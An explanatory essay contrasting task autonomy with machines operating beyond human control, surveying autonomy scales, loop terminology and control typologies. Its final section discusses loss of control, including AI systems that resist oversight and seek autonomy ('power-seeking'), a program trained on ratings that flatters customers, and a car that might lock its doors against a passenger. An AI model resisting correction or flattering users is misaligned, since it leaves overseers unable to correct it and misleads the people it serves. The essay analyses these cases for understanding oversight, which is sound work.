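# Two meanings of machine autonomy: performing tasks independently and operating beyond human control

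## Two things people mean by machine autonomy

When people call a machine autonomous, they may mean that it does a task by itself or that nobody can control it. Engineers, lawyers and journalists use the word for self-driving cars, surgical robots, weapons and computer programs, often without specifying which meaning they intend. People call a hospital program autonomous in the first sense if it reads a patient's records and drafts a treatment plan without help, even though a doctor decides whether to use, change or discard the plan. They call a drone autonomous in the second sense if it loses its radio link in flight and nobody on the ground can call it back, even though its autopilot is only holding the last heading, which takes very little computation.

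The hospital program has task autonomy, which means that it carries out a task, or part of one, without human input while it does so. The drone is beyond control, which means that no person is able, in practice, to direct, correct or stop it. A broken antenna can put a machine beyond control as easily as clever software can. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons and AI is about whether more task autonomy puts machines beyond control, and that dispute is hard to follow when "autonomy" is used for both.

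*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, lists misconceptions common among designers. According to the University of Colorado's summary, the first is that autonomy has a single dimension, when self-sufficiency and self-directedness are different things. Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, quotes their definitions of self-sufficiency as the capability of an entity to take care of itself and self-directedness as freedom from outside control. These concepts only partly match task autonomy and being beyond control. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that needs its owner to empty it is not self-sufficient, even if it cleans the floor without help.

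### The origin of the word, and moral autonomy

"Autonomy" combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Immanuel Kant defined it as the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself" (quoted in the University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots*, 2025). In this moral sense, autonomous people govern themselves, act on their own reasons, and can answer for what they do. "Automaton" also begins with *autos* but does not contain *nomos*. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) links its second half to movement and reports philosophers' complaint that calling vehicles and weapons "autonomous" blurs the distinction between the two words.

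Heather Roff, who has worked for years on autonomous weapons, said in 2013 that machine autonomy is "merely the ability to act in the world" without a person or another machine controlling the act at that moment. Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote her with approval in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and likewise distinguish people, who make choices, from machines, which so far only execute processes. Using the word "autonomy" for both hides a difference that Battaglia (2026) describes in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*. Machines lack a responsible person's ability to give reasons when challenged and to respond to blame with justification or remorse.

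Neither task autonomy nor being beyond control requires any of this. The hospital program cannot answer for its plan, and the drone has no reasons for its heading. Neither machine has goals of its own, though many people picture such goals when they hear of an autonomous AI. Wheeler's *Autonomy* distinguishes a superintelligent machine with self-generated goals from the cars and weapons to which people cede some control within a particular domain. Self-generated goals might well make a machine harder to control, but whether it has them is a separate question from whether anyone could stop it.

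### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers call machines that run by themselves automatic, automated or autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains these terms in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Automatic machines, such as some factory robots, perform actions their makers fixed in advance, whatever happens around them. Automated machines start or adjust their actions in response to feedback from their environment. Autonomous machines combine that feedback with their own analysis of the situation.

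Bächle uses a different classification, in which an automatic system reacts to a simple threshold, an automated one follows elaborate rules that people wrote beforehand, and an autonomous one finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to cases that nobody planned for step by step. Even a thermostat is classified differently under the two schemes. It is automated under the ICRC's because it responds to room temperature, but automatic under Bächle's because it reacts to a threshold.

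The ICRC uses "autonomous" for both automated and autonomous systems because it finds "no clear technical distinction" between them and no general agreement on the terms. Independence from human intervention comes in degrees, with many borderline cases, so some engineers prefer scales of autonomy. People also relabel systems as technology advances, calling merely automated what they once called autonomous and intelligent. An earlier ICRC paper (2016) reported that many experts saw no clear difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that the core legal and ethical questions were the same for both. Roff told the Carnegie Council in an interview (2019) that if autonomy is just doing something without human intervention, the distinction from automation "starts to break down".

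In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) define a machine as autonomous when its course of action takes shape during operation, based on conditions in its environment and without human intervention. They argue that a lack of human intervention is not enough, because it would make a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers autonomous, which they consider absurd. That program needs no human input while it runs, but the programmer has already settled every step. They then imagine a trading program that buys shares in the best company available, by criteria in its code. Its course depends on market data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user to choose, and another picks the first in alphabetical order. The version that asks is less autonomous because it relies on a human to decide.

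This test separates the prime-number printer from the trading program, but it groups the thermostat with a self-driving car. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that the remaining difference between those two is a matter of degree, and Lundgren and Wood likewise recommend a sliding scale. In weapons diplomacy, many participants have preferred to talk about "meaningful human control", which requires control to be informed and effective. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say one attraction of the phrase is that it lets participants avoid the "recalcitrant" problem of telling autonomy from automation. That seems sensible for anyone worried about control, since the lost drone is beyond control even though almost any scheme would class it as automatic.

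### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes a person's role. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither. The doctor with the draft treatment plan is in the loop. The operator supervising a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself is on the loop. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes defensive systems of this kind, whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. A thermostat in an empty house runs with people out of the loop.

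These positions can change without any change to the machine. The ICRC noted in 2019 that an operator needs a permanent communication link to supervise a remote machine from on the loop. If the link fails, the drone's operator goes from being on the loop to being out of it, though the drone is still running the same software.

The two senses of autonomy are also easy to confuse in the phrase "out of the loop." Bächle applies it to systems that no longer require human control, though people usually still monitor them. A machine that does not require control may still permit it. For example, a thermostat runs without anyone watching it, but a person who comes home can turn it down. But a formal place in the loop guarantees little control. Battaglia points out that a person can be present and able to influence some parts of a system while having no control over other parts that matter more.

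It also matters which person is meant. The operator activates or uses the system, the developer designs and builds it, and an authority permits its use. For the hospital program, these might be the doctor, a software company and a regulator. Sparrow separates similar roles in *Killer Robots* when he asks who should answer for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon. He considers the people who designed or programmed it, the commanding officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself.

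Developers, authorities and operators act at different times. The ICRC's 2019 report adopts a distinction between "control by design", which people exercise during development, and "control in use", which they exercise when they activate and run a system. A developer can decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link will hold its heading, circle or fly home. An authority can forbid flights near an airport. Turning the drone round in mid-air is the operator's job, but the operator can't do it without the link.

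*Autonomous control is human control*, an article on the ICRC's blog, argues that the software running an autonomous weapon is itself a means of human control because people wrote it. A commander who uses such a weapon chooses a decision process that people specified earlier over a decision that someone makes live. This argument usefully corrects the image of a machine seizing power from its crew, and it applies to the drone too, since somebody wrote the autopilot. But instructions written last year cannot account for an airliner that has just crossed the drone's path unless somebody foresaw that case. The drone is beyond human control in the sense that people cannot now correct its behaviour, even though they shaped it earlier.

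### What researchers mean and what the public hears

Johnson and Verdicchio attribute much of the public's fear of AI to the word "autonomy". Researchers, they argue, use it as a metaphor for various kinds of computation, but the media and the lay public hear "something out of human control, something worthy of concern and even fear". People unfamiliar with computing associate the word with moral autonomy, the freedom humans have, so they imagine a machine with free will and interests of its own and infer that programming will not be enough to control it.

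Johnson and Verdicchio also criticise what they call sociotechnical blindness, which is talking about AI while leaving out the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain it. To correct this, they propose distinguishing a "computational artefact", which is the program or robot alone, from an "AI system", which is the artefact together with the people and institutions around it. In these terms, the doctor is part of the AI system that produces a treatment, so a full description of that system must include the doctor.

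They argue from examples and other authors' scenarios, such as Steve Omohundro's chess robot that kills to avoid being unplugged, and they don't survey public beliefs. The misunderstanding they describe is plausible, but it remains unclear how many people take "autonomous" to imply free will.

Their reassurance has held up less well. They wrote in 2017 that even a machine that learns stays within the limits of its programming and hardware. They pointed out that a Roomba vacuum cleaner will not fly, and that the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users did not learn to use internet banking. But an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, can open a bank's website without anyone having written an instruction to do so. It is limited to the software and accounts it can reach, and those limits may be very wide.

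Even with a simple machine, people can know the limits of what it will do without being able to intervene immediately. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a robot that waters all the gardens in an area. When its owners see that it has left their own garden, they can correctly infer that it is watering another one, but not which one. Although every movement the robot makes is within its program, an owner who wants to stop it and has no remote switch must first find it.

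Experts also confuse the two meanings. The ICRC says in its 2019 report that an autonomous system is by definition "to some degree out of human control", then lists ways people can control one, including by interrupting it. Read together, the two statements mean that nobody is steering the system at that moment, which is task autonomy. A reader who sees only the first will think that people cannot control the system at all, which is much more alarming. Bächle also writes of growing independence from "human control, intervention and agency", as if the three went together.

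### The proposal to say "independence"

One response is to stop calling machines autonomous. The article from the University of Cape Town argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that robots and AI have none of these because programming and external inputs determine their actions. It recommends calling such machines "independently functional" instead. A self-driving car follows traffic rules without weighing the morality of what it does, and a care robot cannot judge whether reminding a patient to take a medicine is right. The practical reason for changing the term is that people who call a machine autonomous may come to excuse themselves from responsibility for what it does.

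The word "independent" does not suggest a conscience. Using it instead of "autonomous" would also avoid the inference from "autonomous" to "free" to "answerable", a concern raised in both the Cape Town article and Johnson and Verdicchio's work.

Replacing "autonomy" with "independence" would not settle whether a machine performs tasks by itself or operates beyond human control. An independent drone might be one that plans its own route or one that nobody can recall. The article defines independence as "freedom from external control", which leans towards the second, more frightening meaning and would hardly fit a care robot that any nurse can switch off. Bradshaw and colleagues call "autonomous systems" a misnomer because no entity is wholly self-sufficient or self-directed. The same objection applies to "independence", since no entity is wholly independent either. The change would also mean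 abandoning a word that policy documents already use and that, as Bächle observes, lets engineers, politicians and the public talk to one another at all.

Lundgren and Wood would keep the word "autonomy" but have anyone defining an autonomous weapon specify the level of autonomy and the functions it applies to. A drone that only navigates by itself would then have a different label from one that also picks its targets. This kind of description covers what the machine does without human input, but whether anyone can still stop it has to be stated separately.

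## Autonomy as doing a task without human input

An autopilot can keep an airliner on course without the pilots touching the controls, but people still load the aircraft, refuel it and usually fly the take-off. *Autonomy* (2020), an explainer from the University of Queensland's law school, describes adding autonomous functions to an aircraft one at a time. A simple autopilot gives it autonomy in holding course and altitude. Software that plots a route around obstacles adds autonomy in navigation, and an automatic landing system adds autonomy in landing. There is no clear point at which the aircraft itself becomes autonomous. Engineers might agree to call an aircraft autonomous if it taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself, but the word would then be shorthand for the functions they consider critical.

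Task autonomy is therefore relative to a function, a goal and a range of conditions. It also means independence from somebody, usually the operator who would otherwise do the work. In 2015, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American specialists in military technology, recommended thinking about "autonomous functions" instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous, and Lundgren and Wood quote them with approval.

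Lundgren and Wood offer a base definition of an autonomous system, to which others can add detail. It covers machine-based systems that, once activated and if they work properly, can identify and pursue processes "without contemporaneous human input". Those processes must further a broader goal, task or mission set by a human deployer. The word "contemporaneous" allows any amount of human input beforehand, so the hospital program that drafts a treatment plan qualifies even though programmers wrote it and a doctor requested the plan. Because the definition specifies what a system can do if it works properly, a robot lawnmower still counts as autonomous while its motor is broken.

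Under this definition, a machine can choose its own steps while a person decides their purpose. Lundgren and Wood also wanted a definition that would not prejudge later disputes, and they reject any account of autonomy that makes a system uncontrollable by definition. Their definition leaves open whether the deployer can interrupt a running system.

### Goals and uncertainties

Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, defines autonomy mathematically as a relation between a system, a set of goals and a set of uncertainties. Antsaklis, a control engineer, compares "autonomous" with "optimal", which means little until somebody specifies what to optimise and under what constraints. Let G be the set of goals, and let U be the set of uncertainties, meaning things that can vary and that affect whether the system reaches those goals. A system is autonomous with respect to G under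 U if it can achieve every goal in G, in the presence of every uncertainty in U, without outside intervention.

A car's cruise control is meant to keep a roughly constant speed despite uncertainties such as the slope of the road, gusts of wind and the age of the car. An ordinary cruise control can do this only if the road is not too steep, so the same device can be autonomous on a motorway but not on a mountain pass. If there were no uncertainties, engineers could program every step in advance, as they can for the program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. This may be why it sounds odd to call that program autonomous.

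Antsaklis concludes that every autonomous system is a control system, since it needs some mechanism for reaching its goals despite uncertainty. "Control" here means the machine's control over a process, typically through sensors, feedback and moving parts, rather than human control over the machine. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature whether or not anyone can reach the dial. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) reserves "autonomy" for cases in which nobody could write explicit rules for every situation, such as a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences. A thermostat would not qualify under this narrower definition, though it has a low level of autonomy under Antsaklis's.

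To compare levels, Antsaklis multiplies a measure of the goals by a measure of the uncertainties:

L = M(G) × M(U)

An airport train on fixed rails mainly has to cope with varying numbers of passengers. A car crossing a city meets pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning. If both are meant to carry people from one place to another, a car that does this without human input has the higher level of autonomy.

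A second formula uses the outside interventions, I, that a system needs:

L = M(G) / M(I)

*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* uses a home thermostat as its example. Residents have to adjust a simple thermostat when they go out, come home or go to bed. A smart one, with occupancy sensors and a model of what people find comfortable at night, reaches the same goal with fewer interventions, so it has a higher level of autonomy.

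The two formulas agree only because Antsaklis assumes that M(I) × M(U) = 1, which means that a system able to handle twice the uncertainty needs half as much human help. The airport train makes this assumption look doubtful.

The train handles little uncertainty yet needs little help, because its builders removed most of the uncertainty when they laid the rails. Counting the rails as help would change the meaning of "intervention", which refers to what an operator does during the journey. Antsaklis also gives no units for goals or uncertainties, and accepts that comparing systems is more complex when their goals differ. The formulas are more useful for showing what a claim about autonomy has to specify than for calculating anything.

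### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale deals only with the division of work between a person and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying underwater vehicles and robot arms that people operate from a distance. Most engineers know their ten levels in a later wording by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) adapts roughly as follows:

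1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
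9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two researchers wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the levels as guidance for designers. The levels spread anyway, and *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still uses them to classify software in which a person and a program explore data together. It found examples of only five levels. At the most automated of these, the system acts by itself and then informs the person.

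The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer options. Levels 5 to 7 differ in what the person must or can do before the computer acts, and levels 8 to 10 differ mostly in how much the person is told about the action. No level specifies whether the person can interrupt an action that has begun. A thermostat belongs at about level 8, since it switches the heating by itself and shows the temperature to anyone who looks, but a person can also turn it off. "Ignoring the person" at level 10 might describe a computer that does not consult people, which has task autonomy, or one that does not obey them, which may be beyond human control.

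Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have a different level of automation at each stage. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains that a person is typically expected to comply with the machine's proposal when the choice is automated, and to rely on what the machine is doing when the action is automated. Misplaced trust matters more at these two stages than at the earlier ones, because a person may go along with a faulty decision.

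Some specialists would drop such scales altogether. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question how well the scales predict human performance and whether they help anyone design or run a highly automated plant. This is a serious objection to choosing a level from the list and expecting good results, but it matters less to someone who only wants to describe which parts of a job a machine does.

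### From reporting a shortage to placing an order

Suppose a shop buys software to help manage its stock. At first, the software compares the stock of each product with a set minimum and reports shortages. After an update, it recommends an order, such as forty bags of flour from the usual supplier. Another update lets it plan a month of orders. After the last update, it sends the orders to suppliers and emails the manager a list.

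| What the software does | Level out of ten | Stages it carries out | What the manager still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports shortages | 1 | Gathering and analysing information | Decides what to buy and orders it |
| Recommends an order | 4 | The same, plus proposing a choice | Accepts or changes the proposal and places the order |
| Plans a month of orders | 4 | The same, plus proposing a choice | Accepts or changes the plan and places the orders |
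| Places the orders and reports them | 7 | All four | Reads the list and cancels an order if there is still time |

Level 1 describes the shortage report poorly, because the report may save the manager hours of counting. The ten levels cover decisions and actions, so they leave out help with gathering information, which the four stages include.

Planning a month of orders is much harder than suggesting one, because the software has to forecast demand, allow for holidays and delivery times, and avoid filling the storeroom. Its rating stays the same on both scales, though, because the manager still receives a proposal and places the orders. Letting the software send the orders may take only a few more lines of code, but it moves the software up three levels and adds the last stage.

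The shop skipped levels 5 and 6, and the software's output changes from a recommendation to an action between them. At level 5, the software sends an order only when the manager clicks a button, so its output is still a recommendation. At level 6, it sends the order unless the manager objects within, say, an hour, so the flour arrives even if the manager is ill that day.

Other scales also separate systems that need approval for each action from systems that act under supervision. Molina's *What Is an Intelligent System?* (2026) has five levels, running from systems that only inform, through systems that recommend, to full autonomy. At the third level, "assistant" systems need the user's confirmation for each action, and Molina describes the user as in the loop. At the fourth, systems act while a user supervises and may intervene, and Molina describes that user as on the loop.

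*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) describes a spacecraft that can act on its own in one function but only recommend in another. At level 2, the spacecraft can forecast a fault and devise a remedy, but it has no authority to act on its own. At level 3, it can carry out the remedy without approval from the ground, but its plans for the mission as a whole still need approval. A single number for the whole spacecraft is therefore only a summary of its autonomy across functions. Designers of drones, factories and surgical robots have similar scales.

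### What the driving levels combine

Carmakers use six levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) summarises them. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car can take over a specific function, such as steering or accelerating, and at level 2 the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time. At level 3 the driver hands safety-critical functions to the car under certain traffic or environmental conditions. A level 4 car performs all of these functions in certain areas and weather, and a level 5 car does so in every situation a human driver could handle.

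The lower levels differ mainly in how much the driver does, but levels 4 and 5 differ in where and when the car can drive itself. Engineers call the places, weather and traffic in which a vehicle works correctly its operational design domain. The level number does not specify this domain, so a shuttle that circles a business park in dry weather and a taxi that covers most of a city can both be level 4.

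Shneiderman objects more generally that both the driving levels and the ten levels wrongly imply that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes treating automation and human control as separate axes. A surgical robot can be high on both if its automation lets a surgeon make more precise incisions. An airbag is high on automation and low on human control, because nobody has time to intervene, and a mousetrap is low on both.

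He is right that a single line cannot represent all these machines. There is still some trade-off, because the driver gives up input to the task while the car steers. But the driver may still be able to choose the destination, see what the car is doing, take the wheel or stop, and human control consists of these abilities. Whether a car preserves them depends on its design, and two cars at the same level of automation may differ.

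### Difficulty, human input and conditions

The difficulty of a task, the amount of human input and the variety of conditions can change separately, though people often call a machine highly autonomous because its task is difficult. A chess program plays better than any person and needs no help, but the board and the rules never vary. A robot vacuum cleaner does an easy job, also without help, in homes with different furniture, carpets and pets. When the shop's software began planning by the month, its task became much harder, but the amount of input from the manager stayed the same.

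In practice, tasks are often harder when conditions vary more. City driving is hard largely because so much can happen, and engineers can make the task easier by keeping a vehicle in one lane or putting it on rails. To judge a claim that a machine performed a hard task autonomously, one therefore needs to know how much people simplified the setting beforehand and how often they stepped in.

The University of Queensland's law school distinguishes the quantity of human input, such as how often a pilot has to intervene, from its quality, or how high-level the instructions are. A pilot who can tell an aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane does much less of the planning than one who must enter coordinates, altitudes and speeds, even if each gives instructions only once. Molina calls the distance between a request and the detailed actions that fulfil it the "abstraction gap". The gap is much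 wider for a car whose passenger asks to go to the airport than for a thermostat set to 21°C.

Scharre and Horowitz also used three dimensions in 2015: the relationship between the person and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates. The first corresponds to human input. The second is different from the difficulty of the task, since a simple device can do a difficult job in a setting that suits it. The third separates functions with very different stakes, such as a missile's choice of route and its choice of target. None of the three measures the variety of conditions, which Antsaklis and the driving levels cover better.

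### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's capability, meaning how well it performs. To illustrate, they hold the AI model, its tools, its computer and its assignment constant. The assignment is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

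- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and helps to complete code.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads, and asks the user which areas to explore. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly.
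- **Approver (level 4).** The agent contacts the user only when it needs a password, hits an obstacle it cannot resolve or wants to do something consequential.
- **Observer (level 5).** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its activity logs, and has an emergency off-switch but no other means of intervening.

These levels describe the role a design gives the user. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, "agency", for how much an agent could do with its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency but high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback. The levels can also exaggerate small differences. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so after a single easy approval, despite their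 different levels.

Their claim about design holds up well when a developer wants to reduce autonomy. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. The shop could likewise cut off its software's access to suppliers, and the software would go back to recommending orders but plan as well as before.

A developer can let a weak agent run unattended, but that won't make it succeed. Feng and colleagues would still call such an agent autonomous, because they define autonomy by what the developer designed the agent to do. Antsaklis's definition would exclude it, because it requires a system to be capable of achieving its goals. Feng and colleagues do accept that capability influences autonomy, and that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

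The result of the proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, also depends on the agent's capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involvement, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a user helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals and rejections, until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. A weak agent would therefore score below level 5 even if its developer had built it to run alone. Harder tasks or a higher threshold could also lower the score without any change to the agent.

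The test detects some design choices, since an agent that must wait for approval will stall when nobody gives it. But it doesn't separate how much the developer permits an agent to do alone from how much the agent can do alone successfully. The shop's manager would want to know both before letting the software place orders. A new setting can change the agent's permissions in a minute, while improving its ability may require a better forecasting model.

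### Autonomy as learning

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define autonomy differently. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns. By this definition, a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear is more autonomous than one that follows a fixed route, even if both clean without help. A designer may have to give an agent some initial knowledge, but after enough experience the agent's behaviour can become largely independent of it.

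Baker and Phillips use a similar idea alongside their numbered levels. They describe autonomy as a sliding scale from dependence on a machine's design and prior knowledge to independence from them, and compare its ends to a newborn baby and an adult. Their numbered levels, however, depend largely on what a spacecraft may do without approval from the ground, so a spacecraft could move along one scale without moving along the other.

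Lundgren and Wood leave learning during operation out of their base definition and specify it separately, partly because people can hardly test a system properly if it may later change its own program. This difficulty arises even when a person approves every action. If the shop's software learned from sales but only recommended orders, its proposals might surprise the manager, who could refuse them. The manager could predict every order from software that followed fixed minimums and placed the orders itself, but it could still overstock flour while the manager was on holiday.

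## Autonomy as operation beyond human control

A machine is beyond control when no one can in practice direct, correct or stop it. A person in full control of a machine can set its aim, know what it is doing, change its course and stop it. Someone driving an ordinary car on a clear day has all four abilities. A fault or a design choice can remove one ability and leave the others, so control can be partial in many ways.

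### Losing one ability at a time

A driver whose brakes fail on a long hill can no longer stop at will, but she can still choose a destination, watch the road and steer, perhaps into a gravel escape lane. The operator of a roller coaster can watch the train and stop it but can't change its route. Similarly, the user in Feng and colleagues' "observer" role can read an AI agent's logs and switch it off but can't redirect it. If a drone stops sending back pictures and its position but still obeys commands, its operator can turn it without knowing what it is flying towards.

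People less often lose only the ability to set a machine's aim. For example, a museum might rent a guide robot whose tour only the manufacturer can choose. The staff can follow the robot, steer it round a school group and switch it off, but it always returns to the manufacturer's tour. People can also fail to give a machine the aim they had in mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that an AI system can have implicit goals that its designers never explicitly gave it. A company that wants helpful answers may train a program on customer ratings and get one that flatters customers. Its staff can still read the answers, block them and shut the program down.

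Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists five dimensions of control that largely match these four abilities: whether a thing follows a person's values, wishes or instructions, and whether the person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. Each dimension comes in degrees. Control can also be more or less robust. For example, a skilled driver keeps control of a car in rain and when tired, while a novice may need good weather.

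Nyholm adds that control is often divided among different people. This does no harm if they can talk to each other in time. But if the engineer who understands a surgical robot is asleep at home, and the nurse beside the switch can't tell a fault from a normal movement, there may be nobody who can stop the robot before it injures the patient.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that the abilities to review and to intervene can fail separately. It argues that the two are inseparable, because a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. This is sound advice to designers, since preventing an accident requires both noticing the problem and being able to act on it. It would be wrong as a description of machines, because designers often provide one ability without the other.

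The list "direct, correct or stop" doesn't mention knowledge, but the words "in practice" imply that people need it. A manager who has a working off-switch but sees no sign of trouble has no reason to press it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES, also separates comprehension, instruction and control. It defines "control" as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when people can't understand or instruct the system by the normal means. A fuse box gives a householder control in this narrower sense, because it can cut the power to an oven whose buttons no longer respond.

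However, controlling a machine does not require controlling everything that affects it. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a footballer who scores from a free kick on a windy day. The player cannot control the wind, but can allow for it and even exploit it.

### Typologies of control

Some researchers classify control by how a machine interprets what people want. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four types in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

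- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order, so it would presumably pull over first.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

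The types of control range from a car taking every word literally to a car deciding what is good for its passenger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds serious problems at both ends, so its definition of loss of control covers only failures of the two types in between.

These types leave out what happens if the passenger objects. A car that has driven to the gym without being asked might leave at once when the passenger says so, or it might lock the doors. Both cars fit delegated control, but the passenger can correct only the first. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives a broader definition, under which one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the states that the controlling system desires. Under this definition, a passenger who wants to leave and cannot does not control the car.

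Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, derive a different typology from American policy on weapons and vehicles. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is how far people can trust the system's performance, and designers build that trust by testing. Nyholm instead uses "direct" for cases like turning a car's steering wheel, which he considers fairly direct control, and "indirect" for cases like asking a chauffeur to turn.

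Under Firlej and Taeihagh's definition, a machine that had performed well in tests could be under strong indirect control even if nobody could stop it. A chauffeur's passenger, by contrast, can still tell the driver to stop. Trust in a machine's performance differs from the ability to correct the machine, and it matters most where that ability is missing. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of research on automatic control, gave the reason in a 1960 passage that Nyholm quotes. If people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

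### How machines come to be beyond control

A program can be beyond human control in practice because nobody is monitoring it. Suppose an employee sets up a program that emails customers about unpaid bills, then leaves the company, which assigns nobody else to monitor it. After a change to the accounts, the program starts emailing customers who have paid. It continues until someone in the office learns that it exists and stops it. Anyone there could do so, and one customer complaint may be enough to alert them.

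Other machines, such as the drone with the broken antenna or a landmine in a field, are beyond human control because no one can send them commands. Distance can have a similar effect for a short time. A radio signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, which is far too long to stop a rover from rolling off a ledge. People may also choose to give up control. An army may buy missiles with no radio link, perhaps because an enemy could jam one, even though it then cannot call the missiles back.

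A person can have the means to stop a machine but be unable to follow what it is doing because it is too fast or too opaque. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can rely on intervention only if they know enough to see that something is wrong, have time to act, and have a practical way to halt or limit the machine. A person who must approve hundreds of decisions an hour may be able to reject any of them but lack the knowledge and time to judge which ones to reject.

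*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each decision is easy to understand but the overall pattern is hard to see. A professor who heads a research group has an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, for example because the slot is already full. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the professor considers supervising students one of her main duties. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a weekly total of declined meetings would not show who had asked. She can switch the agent off at any time, but she does not know that she should change its behaviour.

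Some machines resist correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses the term "power-seeking" for AI systems that resist oversight and strategically seek greater autonomy. Much simpler programs can also resist. Engineers often install a watchdog, a small program that restarts another program whenever it stops. An administrator who doesn't know about the watchdog will find the main program running again after every shutdown. This resistance comes from a rule that somebody wrote and doesn't require the program to have a wish to survive.

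Finally, people may give a machine authority that they can't easily take back. A port might let a program schedule its cranes and, after a few good years, dismiss the people who used to do it. The manager could still turn the program off, but ships would then queue for weeks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar organisation, which has the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The 2026 review of the evidence on loss of control uses the term "passive" loss of control for the wider process in which competitive pressure and strong trust lead people to delegate important decisions.

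Whether a machine is beyond human control because stopping it would do harm is often a matter of degree. If switching it off would only mean a bad week for the port, one could fairly say that the manager still has control, since he or she has a working switch and merely dislikes the consequences of using it. If switching off a hospital's program would kill patients, few people would say that the staff could, in practice, stop it. The harm from stopping a machine can fall anywhere between these two cases.

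Of these causes, only resistance to correction involves a disposition of the machine, a settled tendency to behave in ways that defeat attempts to change or stop it. Speed and opacity are also features of the machine, but their effect on control depends on the person watching, so a second supervisor or a better display could bring the same machine back under control. Having no one to watch the machine and losing fallback staff are facts about people and institutions, while a lost radio link is a fact about equipment and distance.

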